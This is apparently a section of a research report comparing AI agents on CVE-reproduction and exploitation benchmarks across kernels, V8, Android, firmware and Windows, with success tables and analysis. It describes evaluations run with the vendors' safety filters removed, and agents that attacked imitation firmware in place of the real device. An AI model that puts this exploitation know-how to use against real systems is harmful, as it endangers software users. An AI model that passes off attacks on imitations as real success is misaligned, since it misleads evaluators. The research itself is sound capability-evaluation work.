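Automation has already produced more varied sets of reproduced CVEs within open-source software. The 428 reproductions by Ullah and colleagues cover 267 projects, 22 languages and 141 CWEs, while CVE-Bench (UIUC) covers 36 projects if each WordPress plugin counts separately. The automated work cost an average of $2.77 per CVE, whereas a researcher working by hand would need at least most of a working day. At that price, designers can afford to attempt software they would once have rejected as too much trouble.

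Better agents should also reduce the losses at the reproduction stage. Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. LiveCVEBench, which an automated builder produced in 2026, already includes many tasks with several containers, the kind of set-up on which agents failed in the study by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues expect that browser control would help agents with logins and other steps on web pages.

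But better agents can only reproduce CVEs that meet the eligibility rules. If CVE-GENIE succeeded on every candidate, each software type's share would be the same after reproduction as before. Web applications would rise back to 45.5% of the set and desktop programs to 4.0%, but the set would still contain no commercial products.

The number of candidates also limits what a benchmark can include. At CVE-GENIE's success rate, a designer who wanted 40 desktop tasks would need about 227 candidates, but a whole year's set contained 34. Even if every candidate became a task, the designer would be six short and would have to accept older flaws, search beyond GitHub or find a way to include software without public source code.

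Automated building also introduces a risk that is less serious in hand-built suites. If a flaw enters a suite only after an AI agent has exploited it, the suite leaves out the flaws that agents find hardest, and a high score becomes less informative. The building agent can read the patch and the advisory, which the agent under test may not see, and this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An agent that can't operate a desktop program can't build a task for one either, so the suite can't be used to detect that weakness. Ullah and colleagues have published their failed attempts by software type, so readers can at least see where the gaps are, but nobody outside the CVE-Bench (UIUC) project can tell what its missing half contained.

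## Why kernels, browsers, phones, firmware and closed-source software are scarce

Kernel tasks are scarce even though many kernel bugs are known. The Linux kernel's developers assigned thousands of CVEs in 2025, and two Google projects publish kernel bugs with much of what a benchmark needs. Syzbot fuzzes the kernel continuously, much as OSS-Fuzz does for ordinary programs. In kernelCTF, researchers submit working kernel exploits and explain how they work.

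Each type of target is scarce for a different reason. With kernels, it is mainly hard to find a safe place to run the attack and a way to check the result. With iPhones, it is hard to obtain the vulnerable version at all.

### Kernels

ExploitGym, released in May 2026, has 898 tasks, of which 193 are on the Linux kernel and 185 on V8. The other 520 (58%) are on ordinary programs from 161 OSS-Fuzz projects, and most of these tasks come from CyberGym. Wang, Schiller and colleagues had to rebuild the programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped every exploit at the first memory error. They also included vulnerabilities that people had found without fuzzing. These had no PoCs, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote PoCs for them, which the researchers checked by hand.

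The kernel tasks come from syzbot and kernelCTF:

| Part of a task | Tasks from syzbot | Tasks from kernelCTF |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Source code before the fix | Source code of the target kernel |
| Build | Compiled kernel and its settings | Compiled kernel and its settings |
| Running target | New virtual machine, with kernelCTF's file system | New virtual machine, with kernelCTF's file system |
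| Task description | Bug report and crash log | Researcher's write-up, minus the details of the exploit |
| Reference PoC or exploit | Short program that triggers the bug | Working exploit, which the designers cut down to a PoC for the agent |
| Success check | New | New |

Syzbot supplies about as much as OSS-Fuzz does. KernelCTF supplies more, because a working exploit proves that an agent could succeed.

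That left the virtual machine and the success check. Each connection gets its own virtual machine, which the agent can reset after a crash. The agent's program has very limited rights inside the machine. A secret value sits on a disk the program can't read, even as administrator within its own restricted area, so the agent has to take control of the kernel to get it.

A suite that required only a crash could use a simpler check for Linux kernel bugs, since the kernel has its own sanitizer. CyberGym probably lacks kernel bugs because OSS-Fuzz tests ordinary programs and CyberGym runs its tasks in containers, not because kernel crashes are hard to detect.

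To pass, an agent must find the secret through the flaw in the task. The strongest models often found it through a different flaw, so an AI judge also reads the record of each apparent success. Wang, Schiller and colleagues compared two judges with human reviewers on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the reviewers on all 58, and the other on 56.

Kernel bugs are plentiful, but fewer have a known exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues warn that some of their tasks may be impossible. When an agent fails on a syzbot task, it may be unclear whether the agent was too weak or the bug was harmless.

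KEX-bench, released in September 2026, relies more on bugs that people have already exploited. Jang, Lee and colleagues built its 45 tasks by hand from 20 Linux and 20 Windows CVEs (*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, 2026). At least 16 of the Linux CVEs have exploits in Google's security research repository, which also hosts kernelCTF, so KEX-bench and ExploitGym probably share some bugs.

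In each KEX-bench task, the agent has to complete one step towards taking over a kernel. On Linux, it has to find where the kernel is in memory, make the kernel jump to a chosen address, or read or change a marked piece of memory. The targets change each time the virtual machine starts, so an agent can't pass by repeating an old answer. Jang and colleagues tested the Linux checks on 108 cases, including faked output and crashes that achieved nothing. They ran each case three times, and the checks were right in all 324 runs. They didn't test the Windows check in the same way.

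Designing a checkable task is hard even when an exploit already exists. Jang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the published exploits for 16 Linux CVEs and asked it to turn them into benchmark tasks. For ten of the CVEs, it produced at least one task that passed a check. They think it failed on the other six mainly because it didn't compare how hard the possible goals would be to reach and verify before choosing one. The exercise was still useful, because seven of the 16 tasks that passed had goals the researchers had not chosen themselves.

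Kernel suites can also overrepresent some parts of the kernel. In KEX-bench, 12 of the 20 Linux CVEs are in networking code, and eight of those are in netfilter, which filters network traffic. None of the 20 is in a driver for a physical device, although drivers make up much of the kernel's code. Driver bugs are harder to include because a virtual machine has few real devices attached.

### Browsers

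Browsers also have many flaws, as the Chrome update with 433 fixes shows, but outsiders often can't get the input that triggers a flaw. Google usually restricts access to security reports until most users have the fix, and it keeps the test files from its fuzzers private.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues found a way around this for V8. They searched the public issue tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. For bugs reported by ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system, their PoCs were the tests that developers often add with a fix to keep the bug from returning. For bugs reported by people, they kept the reports with an attached file that looked like a PoC.

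They considered only reports filed after 2024. By then, V8's heap sandbox, a defence that limits the damage from a memory bug, was on by default, so they could test agents with and without it.

The researchers then built V8 at each vulnerable version and ran the PoC, which confirmed 185 of the 403 candidates (46%). That is close to the reproduction rates for CVE-Bench (UIUC) and CVE-GENIE, though the V8 candidates had the advantage of all coming with a PoC. Even so, browser-engine bugs don't seem exceptionally hard to reproduce once a PoC is available. More bugs may be lost earlier, because their reports are still private or their fixes came without a test.

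In ExploitGym, agents attack d8, a small command-line program that contains V8 and runs scripts, instead of a whole browser. Wang, Schiller and colleagues removed d8's functions for reading files and running commands because they would have made the tasks trivial.

Chrome runs the code that handles a web page in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes control of V8 usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. ExploitGym doesn't test that step. It also has no tasks on the JavaScript engines in Firefox or Safari, so its "browser" results describe one component of Chrome and related browsers. ExploitBench also covers only V8.

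A suite could run all of Chrome. The builds would take much longer, and the designers would need a success check outside the restricted process and a way to make the browser open the agent's page. Those are engineering problems, but only Google can release the private reports and test files.

### Phones

Android is much easier to work with than the iPhone. Its kernel is a version of Linux, much of its code is public, and Google offers a virtual Android device called Cuttlefish.

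In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used Cuttlefish to test whether AI agents could turn public Linux fixes into attacks on Android. They selected 152 CVEs, and the agents triggered 38 of them (25%) from an ordinary app. The rate is lower than for V8, but some of the other 114 may be of no use to a malicious app, because Android blocks apps from many parts of the kernel that an ordinary Linux program can reach.

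For the exploitation tasks, the success check installs the agent's app on a freshly started virtual device with Android's normal protections on. The app must take control of the device and read a protected file. Shehada and Qian also tried adapted exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded. This small sample suggests that a virtual device is a reasonable substitute for a phone when the flaw is in the part of the kernel that Android phones share.

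Many phone flaws are in drivers supplied by chip and phone makers, which Shehada and Qian did not cover. Reproducing those flaws would usually require the right hardware.

Google's list of Android flaws, the Android Security Bulletin, would also be a poor source for a suite, because only three of the 17 CVEs that the agents went on to exploit appeared in it during the study.

Apps have a different problem, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered when they set up 13 open-source Android apps on emulators, with servers where needed, to build *MobileCybench*. It isn't a reproducible-CVE suite, because agents had to find flaws they hadn't been told about. A suite of known app flaws would still need similar checks.

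One of the apps is Home Assistant, which controls devices in the home. Its server can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives. A flaw in the app allowed any other app on the phone to report a false location, so a malicious app could have unlocked the door. Such an attack doesn't crash anything, so the success check has to test whether something other than the Home Assistant app changed the recorded location.

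Zhang and colleagues wrote 495 checks, an average of 38 per app. Some were general, such as checking whether the app had crashed or leaked a planted secret. The general checks ran in 80 of the successful attempts and detected none of them, so a suite that used only general checks would have recorded all 80 as failures.

For iPhones, even the vulnerable version is hard to get. An iPhone can install a version of iOS only if Apple approves it, and Apple normally stops approving an old version soon after releasing a new one. Researchers therefore can't put last year's iOS on a phone the way they would install last year's WordPress on a server. Apple's free simulator doesn't solve this, because it runs apps on a Mac without the iPhone's kernel.

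### Firmware and other hardware

Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras, is usually closed source and written for one device. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects 30 firmware CVEs from a pool of 696 for a benchmark released in September 2026. The researchers required firmware they could obtain and enough public evidence to judge whether an agent had reproduced the flaw. They chose ten buffer overflows, ten command injections and ten authentication bypasses.

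ReproBench gives the agent only a CVE number. The agent has to find the firmware, unpack it, identify the faulty program, run it and trigger the flaw. In most other suites, the designers have already done all but the last step. ReproBench leaves these barriers to firmware tasks in place, and its results show how often each one stops an agent.

The first difficulty was finding the firmware, because some manufacturers had removed the download or offered it only in certain regions. He and colleagues attribute the failure of 17% of the 450 runs to not getting the right firmware, even though they had already excluded CVEs whose firmware they couldn't find themselves. Some of these failures were avoidable. For one Xiaomi router, the firmware was assumed to be unavailable in 14 of 15 runs, but the download worked in the only run in which it was tried.

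Another 8% of runs failed at unpacking, in some cases because the manufacturer had encrypted the firmware and the agent couldn't identify a tool to open it.

Running the firmware was even harder. Many routers use MIPS or ARM processors, whose instructions an ordinary x86 server can't execute directly, so an emulator has to translate them. The program may then stop because it can't find settings normally stored on a memory chip that the emulator doesn't have. This stage accounted for 21% of runs.

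In 45% of runs, the agent wrote an imitation of the device's software and attacked that instead. He and his colleagues gave no credit for this, but a designer who used agents to build a firmware suite would have to check for it, because an imitation can crash convincingly without providing any evidence about the real device.

Agents triggered the real flaw in 16 runs, and 12 of those involved two CVEs. One was in a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agents could run its software without translation. The other was in MikroTik's router software, which the company also supplies as a virtual machine. Hardware differences therefore seem to cause much of the difficulty, and manufacturers remove much of that difficulty when they supply a virtual version of their product.

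At least 21 of the 30 CVEs are in routers, many from home brands such as D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda. The suite includes a Zyxel firewall for businesses, but few of the corporate security devices that attackers target with zero-days. This is probably partly because the firmware had to be obtainable. Manufacturers of home routers often let anyone download it, while makers of corporate equipment often ask for a support contract.

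Some flaws in ordinary software also depend on hardware. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) used language models to turn CVE entries into containers with working exploits, and reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs. They say they excluded some others because those needed direct access to hardware that Docker, the most common container software, couldn't emulate. Their example is a flaw in Sudo that depends on physical errors in memory chips. That flaw also appears in their list of 31 failures, so it isn't clear whether they excluded it beforehand or tried it and gave up.

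They also failed to reproduce a flaw in curl, a tool for transferring data. The flaw exists only when curl is built with one of Apple's own libraries, which they couldn't use in their containers. The CVE entry's summary doesn't mention this condition, so a designer who selects CVEs from their summaries may not discover a hardware or operating-system requirement until the build fails.

### Closed-source products

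Lotfi and colleagues chose open-source software over products from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft because access to commercial products is restricted. KEX-bench shows how much a team can do with Windows despite those restrictions.

Each Windows task uses two virtual machines. One runs a pre-patch version of Windows, and the other monitors it through a debugger, because a crashed system can't reliably report its own state. To pass, the agent has to write a chosen value to a chosen address in kernel memory. All 20 Windows tasks have this goal and none of the Linux tasks do, so a difference in scores between the two halves may reflect the goals as well as the operating systems.

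Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of its patches, so Jang and colleagues gave the agents compiled versions of the faulty driver from before and after the patch, along with a tool that turns compiled code back into something like source code. The agents could then compare the two versions, though this takes more work than reading a few changed lines on GitHub.

The licence is harder to get around. Jang and colleagues can't redistribute Windows, so they published scripts that rebuild the tasks from a user's own licensed copy. Anyone without a copy can run the Linux half but can't check the Windows results.

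Vulnerable versions can also be hard to obtain. Lotfi and colleagues installed a Sudo package from the Linux distribution Debian because its version number suggested that it was vulnerable, but Debian had already added the fix, so they compiled the original source code instead. Researchers can't compile a closed-source product themselves, so they depend on the versions that the vendor still distributes, and the vendor has good reason to withdraw one with a serious flaw.

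A lack of source code may hinder the attacking agent less than it hinders the benchmark's designer. In MobileCybench, agents succeeded on 28.8% of tasks with only the compiled app, which the researchers had made hard to read, and on 32.8% when they also had the source. But the apps are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training, and compiled Android apps are generally easier to turn back into readable code than compiled C programs. For both reasons, the gap could be larger for a commercial firewall.

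### What money can and can't fix

Covering Linux, Android and whole browsers mostly requires more engineering, which should become easier as agents get better at building environments. Better agents won't remove Windows licence restrictions or recover firmware that a manufacturer has deleted.

Legal limits affect public benchmarks more than private tests. An AI company or a government institute can buy a commercial firewall, keep old versions of its software and test a model on them without sharing copies, if the licence allows such tests. But outsiders couldn't rerun the test or look for faulty success checks like the ones researchers found in CVE-Bench (UIUC). Benchmark designers may therefore have to choose between covering some of the products that attackers target most and letting other people verify the results.

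| Target | Barriers that money and engineering can remove | Legal or access barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | A virtual machine for each attempt, checks that work after a crash, proof that a bug is exploitable | Few |
| Chrome | Long builds, several processes, checks outside the restricted process | Private bug reports and fuzzer files |
| Android | Virtual devices, separate checks for each app, real phones for hardware flaws | Closed drivers from chip and phone makers |
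| iPhone | Buying phones and writing checks | Apple's control over which versions of iOS a phone can install |
| Router and camera firmware | Emulating processors and missing chips, opening encrypted files | Deleted or region-locked downloads |
| Windows | Paired virtual machines, analysis of compiled code | No right to redistribute Windows |
| Commercial network products | Buying devices and licences, analysis of compiled code | Licence terms, withdrawn versions, downloads for customers only |

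## Whether success carries over between kinds of software

The shortage of kernel, browser and firmware tasks would matter little if a model's success on ordinary programs predicted its success on other kinds of software. It might, because exploiting any flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it fails, testing the guess and continuing when the guess is wrong. A model that improves at this should improve on every kind of software, so even a narrow suite would track its overall ability.

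The opposing view is that different targets need different knowledge. An agent may be able to take over an image decoder with little knowledge of how a kernel manages memory. A kernel crash also gives much less information about its cause than a crash in an ordinary program.

The general-skill view can be useful even if success rates differ between kinds of software. For example, if every model solved kernel tasks at half the rate it solved userspace tasks, a reader could calculate either score from the other. This wouldn't work if the ratio varied from model to model.

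### ExploitGym's results by type of software

ExploitGym allows the most direct comparison because it sets the same goal for userspace programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Wang, Schiller and colleagues asked seven models to run code with rights they shouldn't have. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and a PoC, but not the patch. It had one two-hour attempt per task, with standard defences switched off. The researchers also had special access to the models without the AI companies' safety filters.

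| Model | Userspace (520 tasks) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
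| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

With defences off, the three strongest models on ExploitGym succeeded on V8 tasks at almost the same rate as on userspace tasks, between 1.0 and 1.1 times as often, so their userspace scores would have predicted their V8 scores very well. Wang, Schiller and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace software. The models did solve fewer V8 tasks, but ExploitGym has nearly three times as many userspace tasks.

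The models' userspace scores would have been a poor guide to their kernel scores. GPT-5.5's kernel rate was 0.83 times its userspace rate, while the ratio was 0.30 for Mythos Preview and 0.07 for GPT-5.4. Across all seven models, userspace results have a correlation of 0.99 with V8 results and 0.79 with kernel results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Both correlations depend heavily on the two strongest models.

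The four weakest models had 38 successes in total: 30 on userspace programs, seven on V8 and one on the kernel. If they had been equally good at all three, about 22 would have been on userspace programs, eight on V8 and eight on the kernel. Compared with those figures, they had about seven fewer successes on the kernel and only about one fewer on V8.

Mythos Preview had the most successes overall, but GPT-5.5 had the most on the kernel, by 22 to 12. The kernel gap could be luck, since a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time if the two models were equally good and their runs independent. The agent software also differed. Mythos Preview ran in Anthropic's Claude Code with an extra file of instructions, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex.

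Such differences can change results considerably. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tested the effect of reminding a model during a task, for example to submit its work so far or to continue after it had stopped. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained at least partial control inside V8 on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because connection failures ended more of its runs early.

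Mythos Preview also solved 91 of the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved. If the two models' strengths were unrelated, they would have shared about 21 successes. This favours the general-skill view, since largely the same tasks were easy for both models. But at least ten of the other 29 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved must have been kernel tasks. That is at least a third, although kernel tasks make up only about a fifth of the suite.

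Wang, Schiller and colleagues give several reasons why kernels are hard to exploit, which support the view that kernels need specialised skill. All the processes on a machine share the kernel's memory, so other activity makes its layout difficult to predict. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. A small change in version or settings can require a different exploit, and a crash leaves little information to learn from.

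Some of the kernel failures may come from flaws that the fuzzing system syzbot found but nobody could exploit. Within V8, agents did worse on flaws found by a fuzzer than on flaws reported by people, probably because those reported by people are more often serious. But impossible tasks would lower every model's kernel success rate by the same proportion, so they can't explain why GPT-5.5's ratio of kernel to userspace success was nearly three times Mythos Preview's.

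Part of the difference between models was persistence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they decided a flaw was unexploitable. Claude Opus 4.6 kept working but gained almost nothing after the first half hour, even with a limit of six hours. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Persistence should help on any target, so it probably explains some of the similarity between userspace and V8 results.

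### What happens when defences are on

Real targets normally have their defences enabled, so Wang, Schiller and colleagues took the tasks each model had solved and reran them with the standard defences on. For all three types of software, these include loading code or data at unpredictable addresses. Each type also has a defence of its own, such as V8's heap sandbox or a restriction on which parts of the kernel an ordinary program can reach.

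| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23% left) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Other four models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Total | 246 → 37 (15%) | 87 → 20 (23%) | 36 → 12 (33%) |

The totals count a task once for every model that solved it.

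Kernel tasks were the hardest to solve, but exploits that succeeded there were the most likely to still work against defences. This may be because an agent that can exploit a kernel already has most of the skill needed to get past its defences, or because the kernel defences in the test were less of an obstacle. The pattern is based on only 36 kernel successes, 22 of them from one model, so it may not hold in a larger sample.

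Results on userspace and V8 are also no longer closely linked when the defences are on. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on V8 by 38 tasks to 27 without the defences and by 17 to three with them. GPT-5.5 led on the kernel by eight to three with the defences on. Under those conditions, the V8 results alone would suggest that Mythos Preview was almost six times as capable, while the kernel results alone would favour GPT-5.5. This is better evidence for specialised skill than the results without defences, although the kernel numbers are again small.

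Some of the fall is probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a hard task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. In ExploitBench, where V8's defences are always on, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts on the bugs it managed to exploit. Repeating the solved ExploitGym tasks without defences would have shown how many successes the agents lost to chance.

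### Crashing a kernel and controlling it

A model's ability to crash ordinary programs might carry over to kernels even if its ability to take control of them does not. Jang and colleagues measured the two separately in KEX-bench, recording both crashes and completed steps towards taking over the kernel. The table shows results for the four strongest combinations when the agent had a description and the patch but no PoC.

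| Model and agent software | Linux: crash | Linux: required step | Windows: crash | Windows: required step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 21 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 15 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

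Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and agent software. On Linux, agents caused a crash or a memory-error report in 101 of 275 attempts but completed the required step in only 34. On Windows, they caused 18 crashes in 220 attempts and completed the required step in three. A crash-only check like CyberGym's would have given much higher scores on the same kernels.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 caused the same number of crashes on both systems. On Linux, GPT-5.4 completed five required steps and GPT-5.3-Codex completed three. Claude Opus 4.6 caused only four more Linux crashes than GPT-5.4 but completed nearly three times as many steps. So even among kernel tasks, a model's success at causing crashes only weakly predicted its success at gaining control.

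A PoC raised the success rate across all 11 combinations from 7.5% to 22.8%. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 23 of the 25 Linux tasks and 8 of the 20 Windows tasks. The agent no longer had to find a way to trigger the flaw, but it still had to adapt the PoC to produce the required result.

KEX-bench scores vary from run to run. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times with the PoC, and it completed between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in each run. It completed 21 of them at least once. If two models differ by only a few tasks in one run, their ranking could easily change in another.

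### The same models on several suites

Several models appear in more than one suite, which gives another way to see whether ability carries over:

| Model | ExploitGym, defences off | ExploitBench, defences on | KEX-bench, with PoC | ReproBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 of 898 | 18 of 41 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | 0 of 41 | – | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 of 898 | – | 19 of 45 | – |
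| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 898 | – | 31 of 45 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 898 | 0 of 41 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 898 | 0 of 41 | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 of 898 | 0 of 41 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0 of 41 | 24 of 45 | 1 of 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 0 of 41 | 0 of 45 | – |

A dash means the model was not tested. The ExploitBench column counts bugs on which the model ran its own code in the main test. The KEX-bench column gives results from runs with each company's own agent software.

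GPT-5.4 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved far more of KEX-bench. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 is better at attacking kernels in general, because each model solved one kernel task in ExploitGym. Claude Opus 4.6 may be better at the individual steps and worse at combining them into a full attack. GPT-5.4 also refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, but that is too few to explain much of its low kernel score.

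An agent's score on kernel tasks is hard to interpret without knowing what it had to achieve. Given a PoC, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the Linux tasks in KEX-bench but 0.5% of the kernel tasks in ExploitGym. ExploitGym requires a complete attack, whereas KEX-bench requires only one step. ExploitGym also includes flaws that may not be exploitable, while people have already exploited most of the Linux flaws in KEX-bench.

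V8 results show a similar spread. With defences on, Mythos Preview solved 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks (9%) and 18 of ExploitBench's 41 (44%). ExploitBench's rules were more favourable, since the model could see the patch and had three attempts of up to 300 steps each, any one of which could count as a success. Each attempt cost $204 on average. The model's success rate on V8 was nearly five times as high in ExploitBench as in ExploitGym, a larger difference than the one between its kernel and userspace rates within ExploitGym. Comparing a kernel score from one suite with a browser score from another is therefore very weak evidence about the software.

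Lee and Brumley also provide some of the best evidence for general skill. The public models made the most progress on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. They did much worse on bugs in the compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code while it runs, because an agent has to work out what several stages of compilation will do and when. Mythos Preview's 18 successes were six WebAssembly bugs, three compiler bugs and nine from a group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley conclude that the class of bug matters much less once a model is strong enough.

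That conclusion would suggest that differences between strata shrink as models improve. But six, three and nine are counts of successes, and they don't show equal success rates without the number of bugs attempted in each group. All 41 bugs are also in one engine, V8. A model that has learned V8 thoroughly may handle every class of bug in it and still struggle with a Windows driver.

A low score from an ordinary account may reflect safety filters instead of the model's ability. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 on 88% of tasks before it took any action, and it made no progress towards an exploit on the rest.

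### Targets without source code

The Windows half of KEX-bench comes closest to testing kernel exploitation on closed-source software. Even with a PoC, the best combination solved 40% of the Windows tasks, compared with 92% on Linux. Jang and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to the operating system, because the goals, tools, checks and number of permitted steps also differ. For the same reasons, the gap doesn't show how much harder exploitation is without source code.

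The choice of agent program also affects the two halves differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode. On Windows, it solved 5 in Claude Code and 6 in OpenCode. The model, instructions, tools and limits were the same within each operating system. This suggests that an agent program that helps a model exploit one kind of software may not help it with another.

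MobileCybench comes closer to isolating the effect of source code. Agents scored only four percentage points lower without it, which supports the view that the skill is general, although compiled Android apps are an easier case than Windows drivers.

Firmware was much harder, at least when agents had to do everything themselves. In tests by He and colleagues, five models had three attempts at each of ReproBench's 30 flaws. The agents triggered the flaw in the real firmware in eight of the 150 pairs of model and flaw (5.3%). GLM-5.2 succeeded on five flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on one each, and MiMo-V2.5 on none.

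The 5.3% can't be compared with ExploitGym's rates, because these agents also had to find, unpack and run the firmware, whereas ExploitGym's targets were already running.

GLM-5.2's lead contrasts with the result of its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which had the fewest successes in ExploitGym. He and colleagues attribute the lead to behaviour more than to reasoning ability. GLM-5.2 planned better for failed steps and kept looking for the firmware when other models stopped. Persistence is a general skill, but an agent has fewer chances to benefit from this kind of persistence when a suite supplies a working target. The reversal may also partly reflect ordinary improvement between versions.

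The type of flaw also affected where agents failed. Agents obtained the firmware in 73% of runs on buffer overflows, but got no further than collecting information in half of the runs on command injection. He and colleagues think agents stopped there because a short script can easily imitate command injection without the real device. For authentication bypasses, agents often couldn't identify the faulty program, because a missing check can't be searched for by name as a dangerous function can.

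### Bug classes and languages in repair tasks

Exploitation suites rarely have enough variety in language and bug class to separate their effects. LiveCVEBench does, but it tests repair, and a flaw can be harder to repair than to exploit, or the reverse. For example, a missing permission check may take one request to exploit but a lot of thought to fix properly.

Luo and colleagues combined the results of 34 pairings of model and agent software. The agents repaired 46.6% of operating-system command injections, 25.1% of cross-site scripting bugs, 17.9% of path traversals and 10.8% of code injections. The command injection rate is based on six tasks and the code injection rate on 12, so a few unusually easy or hard tasks could have changed either rate a lot.

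Differences between languages were smaller:

| Language | Repaired | Predicted from the mix of bug classes |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| PHP | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Python | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| C | 23.4% | 23.7% |

Luo and colleagues predicted each language's repair rate by averaging the overall rates for each bug class according to the mix of classes in that language. The close match with the actual rates led them to conclude that bug class explains most of the difference between languages. They reached the same conclusion about web and AI software. If they are right, a suite that covers the bug classes could omit some languages without much harm.

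The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predictions come from the same results they are supposed to explain. Most memory bugs in the suite are in C code, so the overall rate for memory bugs is largely the rate for C. A prediction of C's rate from that overall rate is bound to be about right.

There are also large exceptions. For flaws that make a server send forbidden requests, agents succeeded in 85.3% of repair attempts in Python and none in PHP. For command injection, they succeeded in 67.6% of attempts in JavaScript and 5.9% in Python. But these percentages equal 29, 23 and two successes out of 34, so each may come from a single task that all 34 pairings attempted. The differences could reflect how hard individual programs were to repair rather than the language.

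Another of their comparisons shows how the mix of tasks can mislead. Agents repaired flaws from outside GitHub more often than flaws from GitHub, by 14.7 percentage points, but many of the non-GitHub tasks were SQL injections in simple educational projects. Among SQL injections alone, agents did better on GitHub projects, repairing 46.1% of the flaws there and 32.4% of the others.

Stronger models improved more on some bug classes than on others. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 30.6% of code injections, about seven times Claude Sonnet 4.5's 4.2%. For memory bugs, the rates were 41.0% and 32.7%. The improvement in both classes fits the general-skill view, but the size of the gain on code injections couldn't have been predicted from the gain on memory bugs.

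The most direct support for the general-skill view comes from a training experiment by Luo and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, on records of a stronger agent repairing flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go. Its successful repairs rose almost tenfold in PHP and from none to six in C, although the training data included neither language. Its overall score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 31.1%.

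They also trained a copy of the model on general command-line tasks. With about a third more training records, it reached 21.7%, so much of the improvement didn't depend on seeing security flaws. The original model took about 16 steps and usually submitted its fix without checking it. After training on repairs, it took about 58 steps and tested its work. Those habits would help in any language, but a strong model already has them, so further gains may depend more on specialised knowledge.

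### Flaws found in real browsers and operating systems

The suites contain few browsers and operating systems, so some of the best-known evidence about such software comes from elsewhere. Jang and colleagues summarise Anthropic's 2026 account of Mythos Preview's abilities. According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. It produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with defences turned off. It also took control of the FreeBSD operating system over a network and gained higher privileges on Linux by combining several flaws.

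These results rule out the strongest version of the specialised-skill view by showing that a model that does well on ordinary programs can also succeed against a browser or a kernel. Because the flaws were unknown, the results also test whether a model can succeed without having memorised a published exploit, which reproducible-CVE suites can't test.

A list of successes doesn't give a success rate. The 181 Firefox exploits could have come from 200 attempts or 20,000, and several may use the same flaw. The thousands of discoveries might reflect great skill, a very large number of attempts or both. Researchers also choose where to look, and companies have reason to publish their most impressive results. The discoveries are still real, but these problems prevent a comparison with the model's 20.6% on userspace programs in ExploitGym.

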